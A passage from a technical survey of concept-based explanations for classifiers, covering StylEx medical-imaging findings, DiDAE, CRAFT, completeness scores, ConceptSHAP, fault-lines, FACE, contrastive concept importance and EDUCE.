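| Spoke-shaped clouding of the lens | Cataract | Known sign |
| Wider retinal veins | Smoker | Known association |
| Narrower retinal arteries | High blood pressure | Known sign |
| Enlarged left side of the heart | Abnormal X-ray | Known sign |
| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar | Possibly new |
| More visible vessels behind the retina | Male | Opposite of earlier research |
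| Thicker, denser eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Confounder |
| Lower collarbones | Black patient | Probable confounder |

The panels described all 15 attributes in terms of degree, with words such as "increased", "narrowing" and "dimmer". A few of them, including eyeliner and the spokes of a cataract, can be absent and so could be binary concepts. Most, such as the width of a vein or the height of a collarbone, can't be binary because they always have some value.

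The known signs served as a test of the method. A cataract classifier should respond to cataract spokes, and StylEx found them without being given the concept.

The link between eyeliner and haemoglobin is an example of confounding, in which a third factor links two things without one causing the other. Here the third factor is sex, since women wear eyeliner more often than men and tend to have lower haemoglobin. The researchers had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and adding eyeliner raised the predicted probability of "female". This supports the panel's interpretation, and other studies can use the same check whenever they have labels for the suspected confounder.

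Collarbones look higher in X-rays taken at the bedside. In this collection, 69% of Black patients' X-rays and 76% of White patients' were taken that way, so higher collarbones were weak evidence that a patient was White. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title as the study, confirm that this difference is in the same direction as the attribute. Image exposure was another suspected confounder, because bedside X-rays vary more in quality. The exposure finding needs caution because the study's results link darker, over-exposed images to "abnormal", while its abstract says underexposed.

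Experts can easily find a plausible reason for a wrong result, as happened with the corneal arcus, a ring at the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. Before the medical experts knew the direction of the effect, they reasoned that older patients would have worse control of their diabetes, so a thicker ring should indicate higher blood sugar. The classifier instead associated a thicker ring with lower blood sugar. The photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were comparatively healthy. The researchers found this explanation only because some of them knew how the programme worked, and they then checked it against the data.

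The possible discovery about pale eyelids calls for similar caution. The panel suggested that the paleness might reflect a disease of the eyelid glands that is more common in people with diabetes. But the classifier's AUC was only 70%, which means that it scored a random patient with high blood sugar above a random patient without it 70% of the time. Lang and colleagues set the threshold for a usable classifier at about 80%, and four of the eight classifiers fell below it. Shifting the attribute shows that the classifier responds to it, but the edited images can't show whether high blood sugar makes eyelids pale.

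### From adversarial networks to diffusion models

StyleGAN2 works best on standardised images. Lang and colleagues say it can struggle with photographs of skin, where background, angle and lighting vary widely. Each of their generators took eight days to train on four specialised chips. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) adds that naming attributes by hand is slow, and especially difficult in medicine. It proposes a text-to-image diffusion model as an alternative. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

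Other successors look for directions, which are combinations of latent variables that change together. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) uses a single image to find directions that affect a classifier's predictions, without access to the classifier's gradients. *DiffEx* (2025) explains classifiers of microscope images of cells. It combines an image's encoding with the classifier's prediction and learns directions with distinct effects.

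The most thoroughly tested successor is DiDAE, by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. It encodes an image with a large pretrained network that stays unchanged, such as CLIP. For photographs, it uses a public dictionary of 6,144 directions, which describes each image as a combination of only a few. To edit an image with encoding $z$, DiDAE changes its coefficient $c_k$ for direction $v_k$ to a new value $c_k'$:

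$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

The new value is the largest or smallest found in a set of validation images, so each coefficient stays within its observed range. A diffusion model then turns $z'$ into an image, using a noise code from the original image to preserve its layout and texture.

DiDAE finds the directions that matter to a classifier without needing its gradients. It fits a linear surrogate that predicts the classifier's scores from the coefficients, with a penalty that reduces most weights to zero. It then edits images along the directions whose weights are not zero and runs the classifier on the edited images. A flip counts as verified if the classifier's decision changes and re-encoding the edited image shows that the coefficient moved in the intended direction.

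Bender and colleagues tested the ranking on a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, after filtering its training images so that water jets became a shortcut. The direction for water jets ranked first. The surrogate predicted 444 flips for it, of which 109 changed the real classifier's decision and 92 were verified. A direction that an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire" had the second most predicted flips, with 309, but only 4 were verified, so relying on the surrogate would have greatly overstated its importance. The test was easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had used the same water-jet direction to filter the training images.

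On a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars, with no planted shortcut, the method found a direction named "tracks". The edited images showed that the name was misleading, because the direction stands for a view along receding rails, often with no railway car in the picture. The edits often rearranged the entire scene instead of adding or removing one concept. Further training on the edited images raised the average accuracy over four groups (freight or passenger, with or without tracks) from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, the group of freight cars with tracks had only 28 test images and one error. Correcting that error would raise the average by 0.9 percentage points, so the 0.8-point improvement may be due to a single image.

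The results on larger test sets are stronger. Bender and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a deliberate confounder, retrained them on edited images, and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared. For blond hair in face photographs, retraining removed 35.5% of that error, compared with 23.4% for the strongest gradient-based method, and DiDAE generated about 14 images per second instead of one every 50 seconds. But the dictionary for faces came from labelled attributes, so this isn't evidence for unsupervised discovery. For tumours in tissue images, where the dictionary was unsupervised, retraining removed an average of 35% of the error over four runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gradient-based method removed 22% in its only run. Bender and colleagues haven't yet tested in a blinded study whether people understand the edits, and in the railway and boat experiments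 the first author judged which directions were shortcuts.

### Attributes that are rare in the training data

A generator can't be expected to show an attribute that never occurs in its training data. Whether a rare attribute is found depends on both training and search.

During training, leaving out a rare attribute barely raises the average loss. If a kind of spot appears on one leaf in 1,000 and omitting it adds 1.36 to the classifier loss for that leaf, the average loss rises by about 0.001. The retina experiment shows that the classifier loss can preserve details that an ordinary generator drops, but its effect weakens as the details become rarer.

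The search can miss a rare attribute even if the generator has learned it, because of the step size. Suppose a coordinate is 1 in the share $p$ of images that have a concept, and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a shift of four standard deviations turns the concept fully on only if

$$4\sqrt{p(1-p)} \geq 1,$$

which requires $p$ to be at least about 6.7%. If only 1% of images have the concept, the shift goes 40% of the way. The medical study partly avoided this by measuring standard deviations on 500 images from each class. Only 4.5% of its training images for the cataract task showed a cataract, but half of the images in this sample did. This helps with attributes that are typical of a rare class, but not with those that are rare in both classes.

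DiDAE's edits go to the edge of the observed range, so one validation image with the concept is enough to set the target, but a single faulty image can also set it. In a test with artificial images that each contained about four of 1,000 possible numbers, DiDAE could remove one number without disturbing the others, even though each number appeared in only 0.4% of images. However, the encoder in that test had been trained on labels for the numbers, so the result shows that rare concepts can be edited once an encoder represents them, but not that they can be discovered without labels.

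Comparing the classifier's outputs for originals and reconstructions would have revealed that the generator made every retina look healthy. But this comparison can miss other errors, because StylEx gives the generator the classifier's output and trains it to reproduce that output, whichever features it uses. If the classifier calls a leaf sick because of a rare kind of spot, the generator could draw a common kind instead. The classifier would output "sick" for both images, and the explanation would name the wrong spots.

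## Concepts extracted from the classifier's internal activations

StylEx and the on/off model both need a generator, which may leave out a feature that the classifier uses or replace it with another. If the classifier's internal activations are available, a method can look for concepts there instead. The classifier is then no longer a black box in the sense used so far, but research on such classifiers has produced the most precise definitions of when a set of concepts is sufficient, and these definitions are useful for other methods too.

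### From activations to a list of concepts

These methods split the classifier at one of its layers. The layers up to that point turn an image into activations, and the remaining layers, called the head, turn the activations into class scores. Most methods then follow the same steps:

1. Run a collection of images through the classifier, often cut into patches, and record the activations at the chosen layer.
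2. Cluster or factorise the activations to find recurring patterns. Each pattern is a candidate concept.
3. Show the patches that match each pattern best, so that a person can recognise the concept and name it.
4. Measure how much each concept matters to the output.

The usual clustering method is k-means, which puts each patch in the group whose average activations are closest to its own. If a group consists mostly of grass patches, its concept is grass. However, a patch that shows a paw on grass can belong to only one group.

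Factorisation allows mixtures. Fel (2023), in *CRAFT*, uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the matrix of activations $A$ as

$$A \approx UW^\top, \qquad U \geq 0,\; W \geq 0.$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activations for one patch, each column of $W$ is the pattern for one concept, and $U$ holds the amount of each concept in each patch. Suppose the pattern for "paw" is $(2, 0, 1)$ and the pattern for "grass" is $(0, 3, 1)$. A patch with activations $(4, 3, 3)$ is two parts paw and one part grass. Because no amount can be negative, concepts can only add to each other.

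CRAFT measures each concept's importance with Sobol indices, which are based on how much the classifier's output varies when the amount of the concept varies. It also makes a heat map for each concept, showing where in the image the concept occurs.

The example patches are real pictures, so they contain no errors from an image generator. But removing a concept in step 4 usually means changing the activations rather than an image, and the altered activations may be unrealistic because no image would produce them.

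### Where a score becomes "has" or "lacks"

Factorisation gives the amount of each concept in an input, so someone has to decide how much grass counts as "has grass". The supervised method of Kim and colleagues can learn this cut-off from labelled examples, which unsupervised discovery doesn't have.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, take an intermediate approach. They represent a concept as a direction in activation space and score each part of an input by its similarity to that direction, which is at most 1. They set scores below a threshold $\beta$ to zero and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that a low score only means that the part is not close to the concept, so differences between low scores are meaningless. They used thresholds of 0.2 for pictures of shapes, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for photographs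 of animals.

Next, they rescale each patch's scores to form a vector of length 1, which also discards the scores' overall strength. Suppose one patch scores 0.6 for "beak" and 0.8 for "feathers", and another scores 0.45 and 0.6. After rescaling, both score 0.6 and 0.8. If only one concept passes the threshold, its rescaled score is 1 however weak it was, so the score is effectively binary.

A threshold can also hide weak evidence that is spread across several concepts. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a classifier adds up its evidence for "bird". An image that scores 0.25 on each of three concepts gives the classifier more evidence than an image that scores 0.6 on one and 0 on the other two. But in an explanation that uses only "has" and "lacks", the first image would lack all three concepts.

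### The completeness score

Before Yeh and colleagues, discovery methods typically rated concepts one at a time. Ten concepts with high ratings may still be far from enough to explain the classifier's predictions. Yeh and colleagues therefore measure how well the whole set can replace the activations. They train a small network $g$ to reconstruct the activations from the concept scores $v_c(x)$, pass the result through the classifier's own head $h$, and compare accuracies:

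$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier, $y$ is the true class and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. With 50 equally common classes, guessing is right 2% of the time. If the classifier is 90% accurate and the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores is 81%, completeness is $79/88 \approx 0.90$.

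Completeness can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if an odd number of $m$ properties are present, and each property is present in half the inputs, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the properties can only guess the output, so the completeness of those $m-1$ concepts is 0. Adding the last concept raises completeness to 1.

A high completeness score has three limitations, all of which follow from its definition. First, the score compares predictions with the true classes, not with the classifier's outputs. If a classifier and its concept-based version were both 90% accurate but made their mistakes on different inputs, completeness would be 1 even though they disagreed on 20% of inputs.

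Correlated concepts can also raise the completeness score. Since $g$ is trained to recover the true class, it can use the sky to predict "plane" even if the original classifier relies on wings. Completeness measures whether the concept scores carry enough information to predict the class, not whether the classifier relies on those concepts.

Finally, Yeh and colleagues keep a separate score for each concept at every part of the input. In their example of a layer with 7 by 7 positions, five concepts give 245 numbers, which record how strongly each concept occurs and where. A list of which of the five concepts are present in an image contains much less information, so its completeness may be much lower.

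### Searching for a complete set

To discover concepts, Yeh and colleagues adjust the concept directions and $g$ together, while the classifier stays fixed. They maximise the log probability that the head gives to the true class, plus a regulariser:

$$R(c) = \lambda_1 \cdot \big(\text{average similarity of each concept to its } K \text{ closest patches}\big) - \lambda_2 \cdot \big(\text{average similarity between concepts}\big)$$

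The first part favours concepts with many close examples, which should make them easier to recognise. The second discourages duplicate concepts. In most experiments, $K$ was half the average number of images per class.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on artificial images for which they knew the correct concepts. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape in random colours and positions, each with a 50% chance of appearing. The classifier had to predict 15 labels that depended only on the first five shapes. For example, one label was positive if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 was present. Each method had to find five concepts. For each method, eight graduate students then looked at the ten closest patches for each concept and chose the shape that the patches had in common.

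| Method | Relevant shapes identified, out of 5 | Alignment with the true shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 0.86 |
| ACE (clusters chosen by importance) | 3.0 | 0.74 |

The alignment column is the closest this test comes to binary concepts. It shows how accurately a cut-off on a concept's highest score in an image predicts whether the shape is present. The other methods found the same shape twice, combined two shapes in one concept, or found shapes that had no effect on the labels.

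This is good evidence that the search can recover the right binary concepts when they exist. But the researchers gave every method the correct number of concepts, and the shapes occurred independently of each other. With photographs, nobody knows the correct number, and concepts are likely to occur together, as grass tends to with rabbits.

### ConceptSHAP

Completeness belongs to the whole set, so Yeh and colleagues also need a way to divide it among the concepts. They use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The importance of concept $c_i$ in a set $C$ of $m$ concepts is

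$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\big].$$

The score for $c_i$ is the average rise in completeness when $c_i$ is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts one at a time. For example, concept A alone might have a completeness of 0.5, B alone 0.3, and the two together 0.9.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
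|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.9, the completeness of the pair. Shapley values always add up to the completeness of the full set of concepts. They are the only way to divide this total that gives equal shares to interchangeable concepts, gives nothing to concepts that never change the completeness, and adds a concept's shares together when completeness scores are added together.

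Shares can mislead when concepts overlap. If A and B are duplicates, with a completeness of 0.8 whether used alone or together, each gets a share of 0.4. A user might conclude that neither is very informative, although either could replace the pair. The number of subsets doubles with each added concept, so Yeh and colleagues estimate the shares by regression instead of testing every subset.

Yeh and colleagues' experiment with film reviews shows that ConceptSHAP differs from influence on the classifier. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. The researchers then intervened on the input by adding phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Without added phrases, the average score was 0.516, where 1 is most positive.

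| Typical content | ConceptSHAP | Average score after adding phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct criticism ("awful", "waste") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| Milder negative wording ("not", "doesn't") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| Remarks about the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| Strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism changed the output most, but milder wording had the highest ConceptSHAP. Yeh and colleagues suggest that milder wording helps with weakly negative reviews, which direct criticism doesn't cover. So the ConceptSHAP ranking is no substitute for changing the input and observing the output. (The four values also add up to 0.90 and not 0.97, although by definition they should equal the completeness of the set.)

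### The fewest concepts that change the decision

A complete set of concepts is meant to cover all of a classifier's predictions, but a user may only want to know what would have changed a single prediction. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) looks for the smallest set of concepts to add to or remove from an image so that the classifier outputs a particular other class. The paper calls this set a fault-line, a term from psychology for the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

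*CX-ToM*, a follow-up by Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), gives some examples. Adding stripes turns a dog into a thylacine, an extinct marsupial, and removing bumps turns a toad into a frog. Turning a goat into a sheep requires both adding wool and removing the beard and horns. The explanation for why the image is a goat and not a sheep is that it has a beard and horns and lacks wool. This explanation has the same form as the one for the letter E, with sheep as the contrast class.

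A fault-line can combine several changes, so it can also explain why an E is not a D, which the on/off model can't do by flipping one switch at a time.

*CX-ToM* finds candidate concepts using the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some pattern across the image. It uses gradients to locate the image regions that most influence a class score, then groups similar regions with k-means. This gives one set of concepts for the current class and one for the alternative, and the search selects from both. With thousands of classes, a user can't examine every pair, so *CX-ToM* also chooses the alternative class based on an estimate of what the user already understands. For a photograph of a woman, it chooses "deer" if the user doubts that the classifier can recognise people at all, and "man" otherwise.

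According to *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), CoCoX does not enforce constraints that keep its changes valid. A photograph of the same goat with wool and without horns might therefore not be classified as "sheep".

Dhurandhar and colleagues had earlier combined present and absent features in a similar way, but with pixels. Their pertinent negatives (missing features that would change the class if added) correspond to the concepts that a fault-line adds. Their pertinent positives are a minimal set of present features sufficient for the class, which is different from the concepts that a fault-line removes.

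Suppose a classifier outputs "goat" if an animal has a beard or horns, and our goat has both. The beard alone is enough for that output, so it is a pertinent positive, but one has to remove both features to change the output. If the classifier instead requires both features, the pertinent positive consists of both, and removing either one changes the output. "It is a goat because it has a beard" could therefore mean that the beard is enough for the output or that removing the beard would change it. An explanation should make clear which is meant.

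### FACE: keeping the output intact

Fault-lines and importance scores can be no better than the concepts they use. Ordinary factorisation reconstructs activations as closely as possible, whether or not the classifier's head responds to the information lost in the process. It may therefore find clear concepts, such as fur and ears, but leave out what the classifier uses.

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, demonstrate the problem with images that a network classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. Their remedy is to add the change in the classifier's output to the quantity that factorisation minimises:

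$$\min_{U \geq 0,\, W \geq 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|A - UW^\top\big\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^\top)\big]$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second compares the class probabilities before and after reconstruction, much as StylEx's classifier loss does for images.

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and with ICE, another factorisation method, using 25 concepts. They measured the change in the output and ran two tests. The deletion test removes the most important concepts step by step and scores how quickly accuracy falls, and the insertion test adds them to blank activations and scores how quickly it recovers. These are the results for ten ImageNet classes and the network ResNet-34:

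| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in output (KL) | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

FACE has the largest reconstruction error but changes the output least, so reconstructing the activations more closely doesn't always preserve the output better. Its improvement over CRAFT in preserving the output is small here but larger on face photographs, where the divergence fell from 0.110 to 0.021. Some of FACE's advantage in the insertion test comes from its training, because once every concept is restored, the activations equal the reconstruction that FACE was trained to get right.

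Bhusal and colleagues also prove that a small divergence limits how much the class probabilities can change. The limit is loose at the values they measured. If the divergence is computed with natural logarithms, a value of 0.220 still allows the probability of a class to change by up to $\sqrt{0.220/2} \approx 0.33$.

More faithful concepts can be less intuitive. For a classifier of grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was hair, while FACE's was facial features. If FACE's result is right, the classifier may be judging age from the face, which would be useful to know. But a user shown patches of faces as evidence for grey hair might just as easily think the method has failed. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test how people understand the concepts, and they evaluated only images that the classifier got right. The weight $\lambda$ also must be tuned for each dataset, since on ImageNet values of 1,000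 or more made the concepts less faithful again.

### Attributing the margin between two classes

CRAFT and FACE measure a concept's importance for one class at a time. That can be misleading when the question is why the classifier chose a beagle over an English foxhound. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, instead explain the margin, which is the score of class $a$ minus the score of class $b$:

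$$M_{a,b}(x) = z_a(x) - z_b(x)$$

They factorise the activations of the target class and attribute the margin to the concepts with integrated gradients. This method starts with all concept amounts at zero, raises them gradually to their actual values, and adds up each concept's effect on the way. Visser and colleagues use the last layer before the class scores, where the remaining step is linear, and there the calculation becomes simple. A concept's contribution is its amount $u_i$ times the difference between its weights for the two classes:

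$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i\,\big(w_{a,i} - w_{b,i}\big)$$

Suppose the concept "floppy ears" has an amount of 2 and weights of 1.5 for beagle and 1.8 for foxhound. It adds 3 to the beagle score, so an ordinary ranking could put it first. But it adds 3.6 to the foxhound score, so it contributes −0.6 to the beagle's margin over the foxhound, which makes it evidence for the foxhound.

Visser and colleagues found such a case in a ResNet-50 network with ten concepts per class. One concept extracted from beagle images strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but barely separated the two breeds, because it raised both scores. When the beagle was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

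Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary importance rankings was clearest for concepts that favour the other class. The researchers advise caution about the contributions' exact sizes, because factorisation loses some of the activations, and they trust the ranking and signs more.

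Starting from zero is a serious limitation for explanations that mention absences, because an absent concept has $u_i = 0$ and therefore contributes 0. For example, when an image of an E is classified as E rather than B, the missing right stroke is the main reason, but its contribution to the margin between the two letters is 0. The bottom and middle strokes support both letters about equally, so their contributions are small too, and most of the margin is in the starting value, which is not attributed to any concept. Starting from the average amounts would solve this, because the right stroke's drop from its average to zero would then raise the margin. The method would also need a right-stroke concept, which it is unlikely to extract from images of Es alone. Visser and colleagues propose testing concept dictionaries shared by all classes.

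### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

FACE shows that reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to the output. Kůr and colleagues work out what it does guarantee. They distinguish three errors, each averaged over the inputs as a root mean square. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and those rebuilt from the concepts. Fidelity error is the resulting difference in the output. Model completeness error is the smallest difference that any function of the concepts could achieve, including functions unlike the classifier's own head. They prove that

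$$\text{completeness error} \;\leq\; \text{fidelity error} \;\leq\; L \cdot \text{reconstruction error},$$

where $L$ is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference in activations. The first inequality holds because the classifier's own head, applied to the rebuilt activations, is one of the functions allowed. Unlike the score of Yeh and colleagues, this completeness error compares predictions with the classifier's outputs, so it also covers the classifier's mistakes.

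Kůr and colleagues compared these limits with the actual errors on a ResNet-50, using five concept extraction methods and sets of 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit at the last layer before the class scores, and about a tenth at an earlier layer. Most of the reconstruction error was in directions that barely affect the head's output. A large limit therefore doesn't show that the concepts are bad, although a small one is reassuring. Training new functions to predict the outputs from the same concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the rebuilt activations already captured most of the information in the concepts that helps predict the outputs.

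The framework also covers attributions, including additive ones like those of Visser and colleagues. If both the step from concepts to activations and the head are linear (apart from a constant), the contributions add up exactly to the output for the rebuilt activations, so their sum differs from the real output only by the fidelity error. With a nonlinear step, the guaranteed limit on the error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, too large to be useful in practice.

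These results do not automatically hold for yes/no statements. In the framework, each concept has a representation, which can be an amount or a map of amounts, and a separate function that converts that representation to a value from 0 to 1. The guarantees apply to the representations. If an explanation reports only whether each amount exceeds a threshold, its completeness has to be measured again from the thresholded values.

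### Why complete sets are long or hard to name

Keeping all the activations is a trivial way to get a complete set of concepts. The last layer of a ResNet-50 before the class scores has 2,048 activations. Treating each one as a concept gives a reconstruction error of zero, and so a completeness error of zero, but nobody could read the explanation.

A small set of concepts can also be complete, but the concepts may not be meaningful. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 50 animals, numbered from 0 to 49. Each number can be written with six binary digits, so six binary concepts, one per digit, determine the output completely, and no set of five could. But the last concept would be "the animal's number is odd", which applies to an arbitrary half of the animals and has no other description.

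Yeh and colleagues' regulariser discourages such codes by requiring each concept to have similar-looking examples, but this makes the list of concepts longer. For photographs of 50 kinds of animals, they searched for 70 concepts and had 53 left after removing near duplicates. Some, such as grass, are easy to name, but others are harder, such as a furry or rough texture on a plain background, or a side view of a face that many animals share. The list for film reviews has only four concepts, but that task has only two classes, and "remarks about the plot" is a vague name for something that makes a review more positive.

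Shortening the list of concepts can leave out part of the classifier's decision. In the Shapley example, keeping only A reduces completeness from 0.9 to 0.5. This loss of 0.4 is larger than B's completeness alone because B adds more when combined with A. With FACE, the deletion and insertion scores rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off, so limiting the explanation to five concepts would have made it noticeably less faithful for those classifiers.

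Fault-lines are short for a different reason, since they list only what would change one decision. Suppose a classifier of skin lesions gives 3 points for an irregular border, 2 for uneven colour and 2 if the image has no colourful patch, and outputs "malignant" at 5 points or more. A lesion with all three properties has 7 points. A smooth border would reduce the total to 4 and change the output, but changing either of the other properties alone would leave it at 5. The smallest fault-line is the border, which is a true and medically sensible explanation that doesn't mention the patch. But if a lesion has an irregular border and even colour, the output depends on the patch, because the total is 5 without it and 3 with it. If a collection includes both cases, border and colour together can't recover all of the classifier's outputs, so measuring completeness would show that a concept is missing.

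## Making predictions through a layer of concepts: EDUCE, SurroCBM and LCBM

A set of concepts extracted from a trained classifier may leave out part of what the classifier uses. A concept layer is meant to prevent this by making the model compute every prediction from concept values alone. For example, if the model's last step receives only ten bits, a list of those bits covers everything that step uses.

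However, a model with such a layer is separate from the classifier that needs explaining. EDUCE, for text, and LCBM, for images, are new classifiers that learn from correct labels and explain their own predictions. They can explain an existing classifier only if they are trained on its outputs instead of the correct labels. SurroCBM is a surrogate, designed to imitate an existing classifier. Even so, a surrogate can match a classifier's outputs without using the same features. For example, it could recognise aeroplanes by the sky behind them while the classifier relies on their wings.

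### EDUCE: one excerpt and one bit per concept

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, present a text classifier that predicts from a short list of bits, one for each concept. In their main experiments there are ten. The model handles a text as follows:

1. For each concept, it chooses one excerpt of 3 to 10 consecutive words. A recurrent neural network reads the whole text and gives every word a probability of being the excerpt's first word, and then of being its last.
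2. It averages the word vectors of the excerpt (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings) into a single vector $s_c$. The concept is present with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\alpha_c \cdot s_c)$, where $\alpha_c$ is a learned weight vector, and a random draw sets the bit $z_c$ to 1 or 0.
3. It predicts the class from the bits alone, by adding up each class's weights for the concepts that are present.

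In the paper's example, the model classifies a news item as "Business". A phrase about retail sales bouncing back activates a concept that a reader would call "economy", and "the government said" activates one they would call "politics". The model also selects "a midsummer slump" as the excerpt for a third concept, but the phrase doesn't activate it.

The last step has no constant term, so an absent concept adds nothing to any class. Suppose "economy" adds 3 to the score for Business and nothing to World, while "politics" adds 1 to Business and 2.5 to World. With both present, Business leads by 4 to 2.5. Without "economy", World would lead by 2.5 to 1, so World is the contrast class. Ten bits allow only 1,024 codes, few enough to list the model's output for each. Has-or-lacks explanations with contrast classes therefore come directly from the weights, without an image generator or similar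 tool. But these explanations are about the bits, and flipping a bit doesn't produce a text that lacks the concept.

Choosing an excerpt and drawing a bit are both random steps that block gradients. For the bits, Bouchacourt and Denoyer pass the gradient through as though the draw weren't there. For the excerpts, they use reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely if it led to a lower loss.

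### An auxiliary classifier that keeps concepts distinct

These three steps don't ensure that a bit has the same meaning in every text. Four bits are enough to give each of 14 classes its own code, so a model with ten bits can classify texts correctly in many ways. For example, the same bit could turn on for retail sales in one text and for swimming in another.

Bouchacourt and Denoyer therefore train a second classifier alongside the first. It receives each excerpt that turned a concept on, and has to identify which concept the excerpt came from. Nobody needs to label anything, because the correct answer is just the concept's position in the list. Its loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, joins the loss for predicting the class:

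$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y \mid z) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{c} -z_c \log p_\theta(c \mid s_c)$$

If the same excerpt turns on two concepts, the second classifier can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. If the two concepts use clearly different phrases, the loss is close to zero. A concept that is off adds nothing to this extra loss, so minimising it also favours turning on few concepts in each text.

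The main tests used DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and AGNews, a collection of news items in four categories. To measure how recognisable the concepts were, Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained a new classifier on some of the excerpts from a trained model and tested whether it could assign the rest to the right concept. With ten equally common concepts, guessing would be right 10% of the time.

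| Data | Model | Accuracy | Concept recognisability | Concepts present per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Unrestricted network | 98.75% | – | – |
| DBpedia | Bits, no auxiliary loss | 97.4% | 25.9% | 5.5 |
| DBpedia | Bits, penalty on the number present | 96.5% | 44% | 3.1 |
| DBpedia | EDUCE | 97.0% | 82.4% | 3.5 |
| AGNews | Unrestricted network | 92.08% | – | – |
| AGNews | Bits, no auxiliary loss | 88.2% | 31.0% | 5.2 |
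| AGNews | Bits, penalty on the number present | 86.3% | 56% | 2.2 |
| AGNews | EDUCE | 87.5% | 78% | 2.4 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from predicting through bits. On AGNews, this lowers accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, and the auxiliary loss that makes the bits recognisable lowers it by a further 0.7. On DBpedia, together they raise the error rate from 1.25% to 3%, so the model makes more than twice as many mistakes. Ten bits are more than enough to tell 14 classes apart, so a shortage of bits can't be the cause. More likely causes are that the model judges each concept from a single short excerpt, and that training through random draws is difficult.

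Recognisability can also be misleading on its own. With a much stronger penalty on the number of concepts present, recognisability on AGNews reached 89%, higher than EDUCE's, but texts then contained only 0.5 concepts on average, and accuracy fell to 53%.

### Recognisable phrases that don't name anything

On AGNews, Bouchacourt and Denoyer could name most of the concepts they examined, such as computing, finance, sport and government, though one was unclear. The clearest results came from beer reviews, where the model predicted an overall score and ratings for look, smell, palate and taste. People had marked which aspect each sentence of the test reviews was about. Of the words selected for one concept, 97% were in passages about appearance, and 92% of those selected for another were in passages about smell. The predicted ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a typical error of 0.109, compared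 with about 0.094 for the unrestricted network.

The DBpedia concepts are much harder to name. The excerpts for one include "a secondary school", "a house at" and "a major poet". Those for another include "is a village" and "was a type viia u-boat". A simple classifier can tell many of these excerpts apart by the words "is" and "was", so the concepts can score well on recognisability even though neither indicates what an article is about.

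A likely reason the model can reach 97% with concepts like these is that the network reads the whole article before it selects an excerpt. It could work out the category first, then select a phrase that turns the bit on or off to suit that prediction. Most encyclopedia entries contain a phrase like "is a village" or "is a company", so we learn little from its presence, but we may learn a lot from the network selecting it. The last step uses only the bits, as promised, but if so, the reason for their values is hidden in the step before.

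This also affects the meaning of "lacks". In EDUCE, a concept is absent if the chosen excerpt didn't turn it on, even if another excerpt in the same text would have. One could check for this by trying every excerpt, since a text of 50 words has fewer than 400 of the allowed lengths. If any of them turns on a concept marked absent, the explanation is wrong under the ordinary meaning of "lacks".

### SurroCBM: shared concepts for several classifiers

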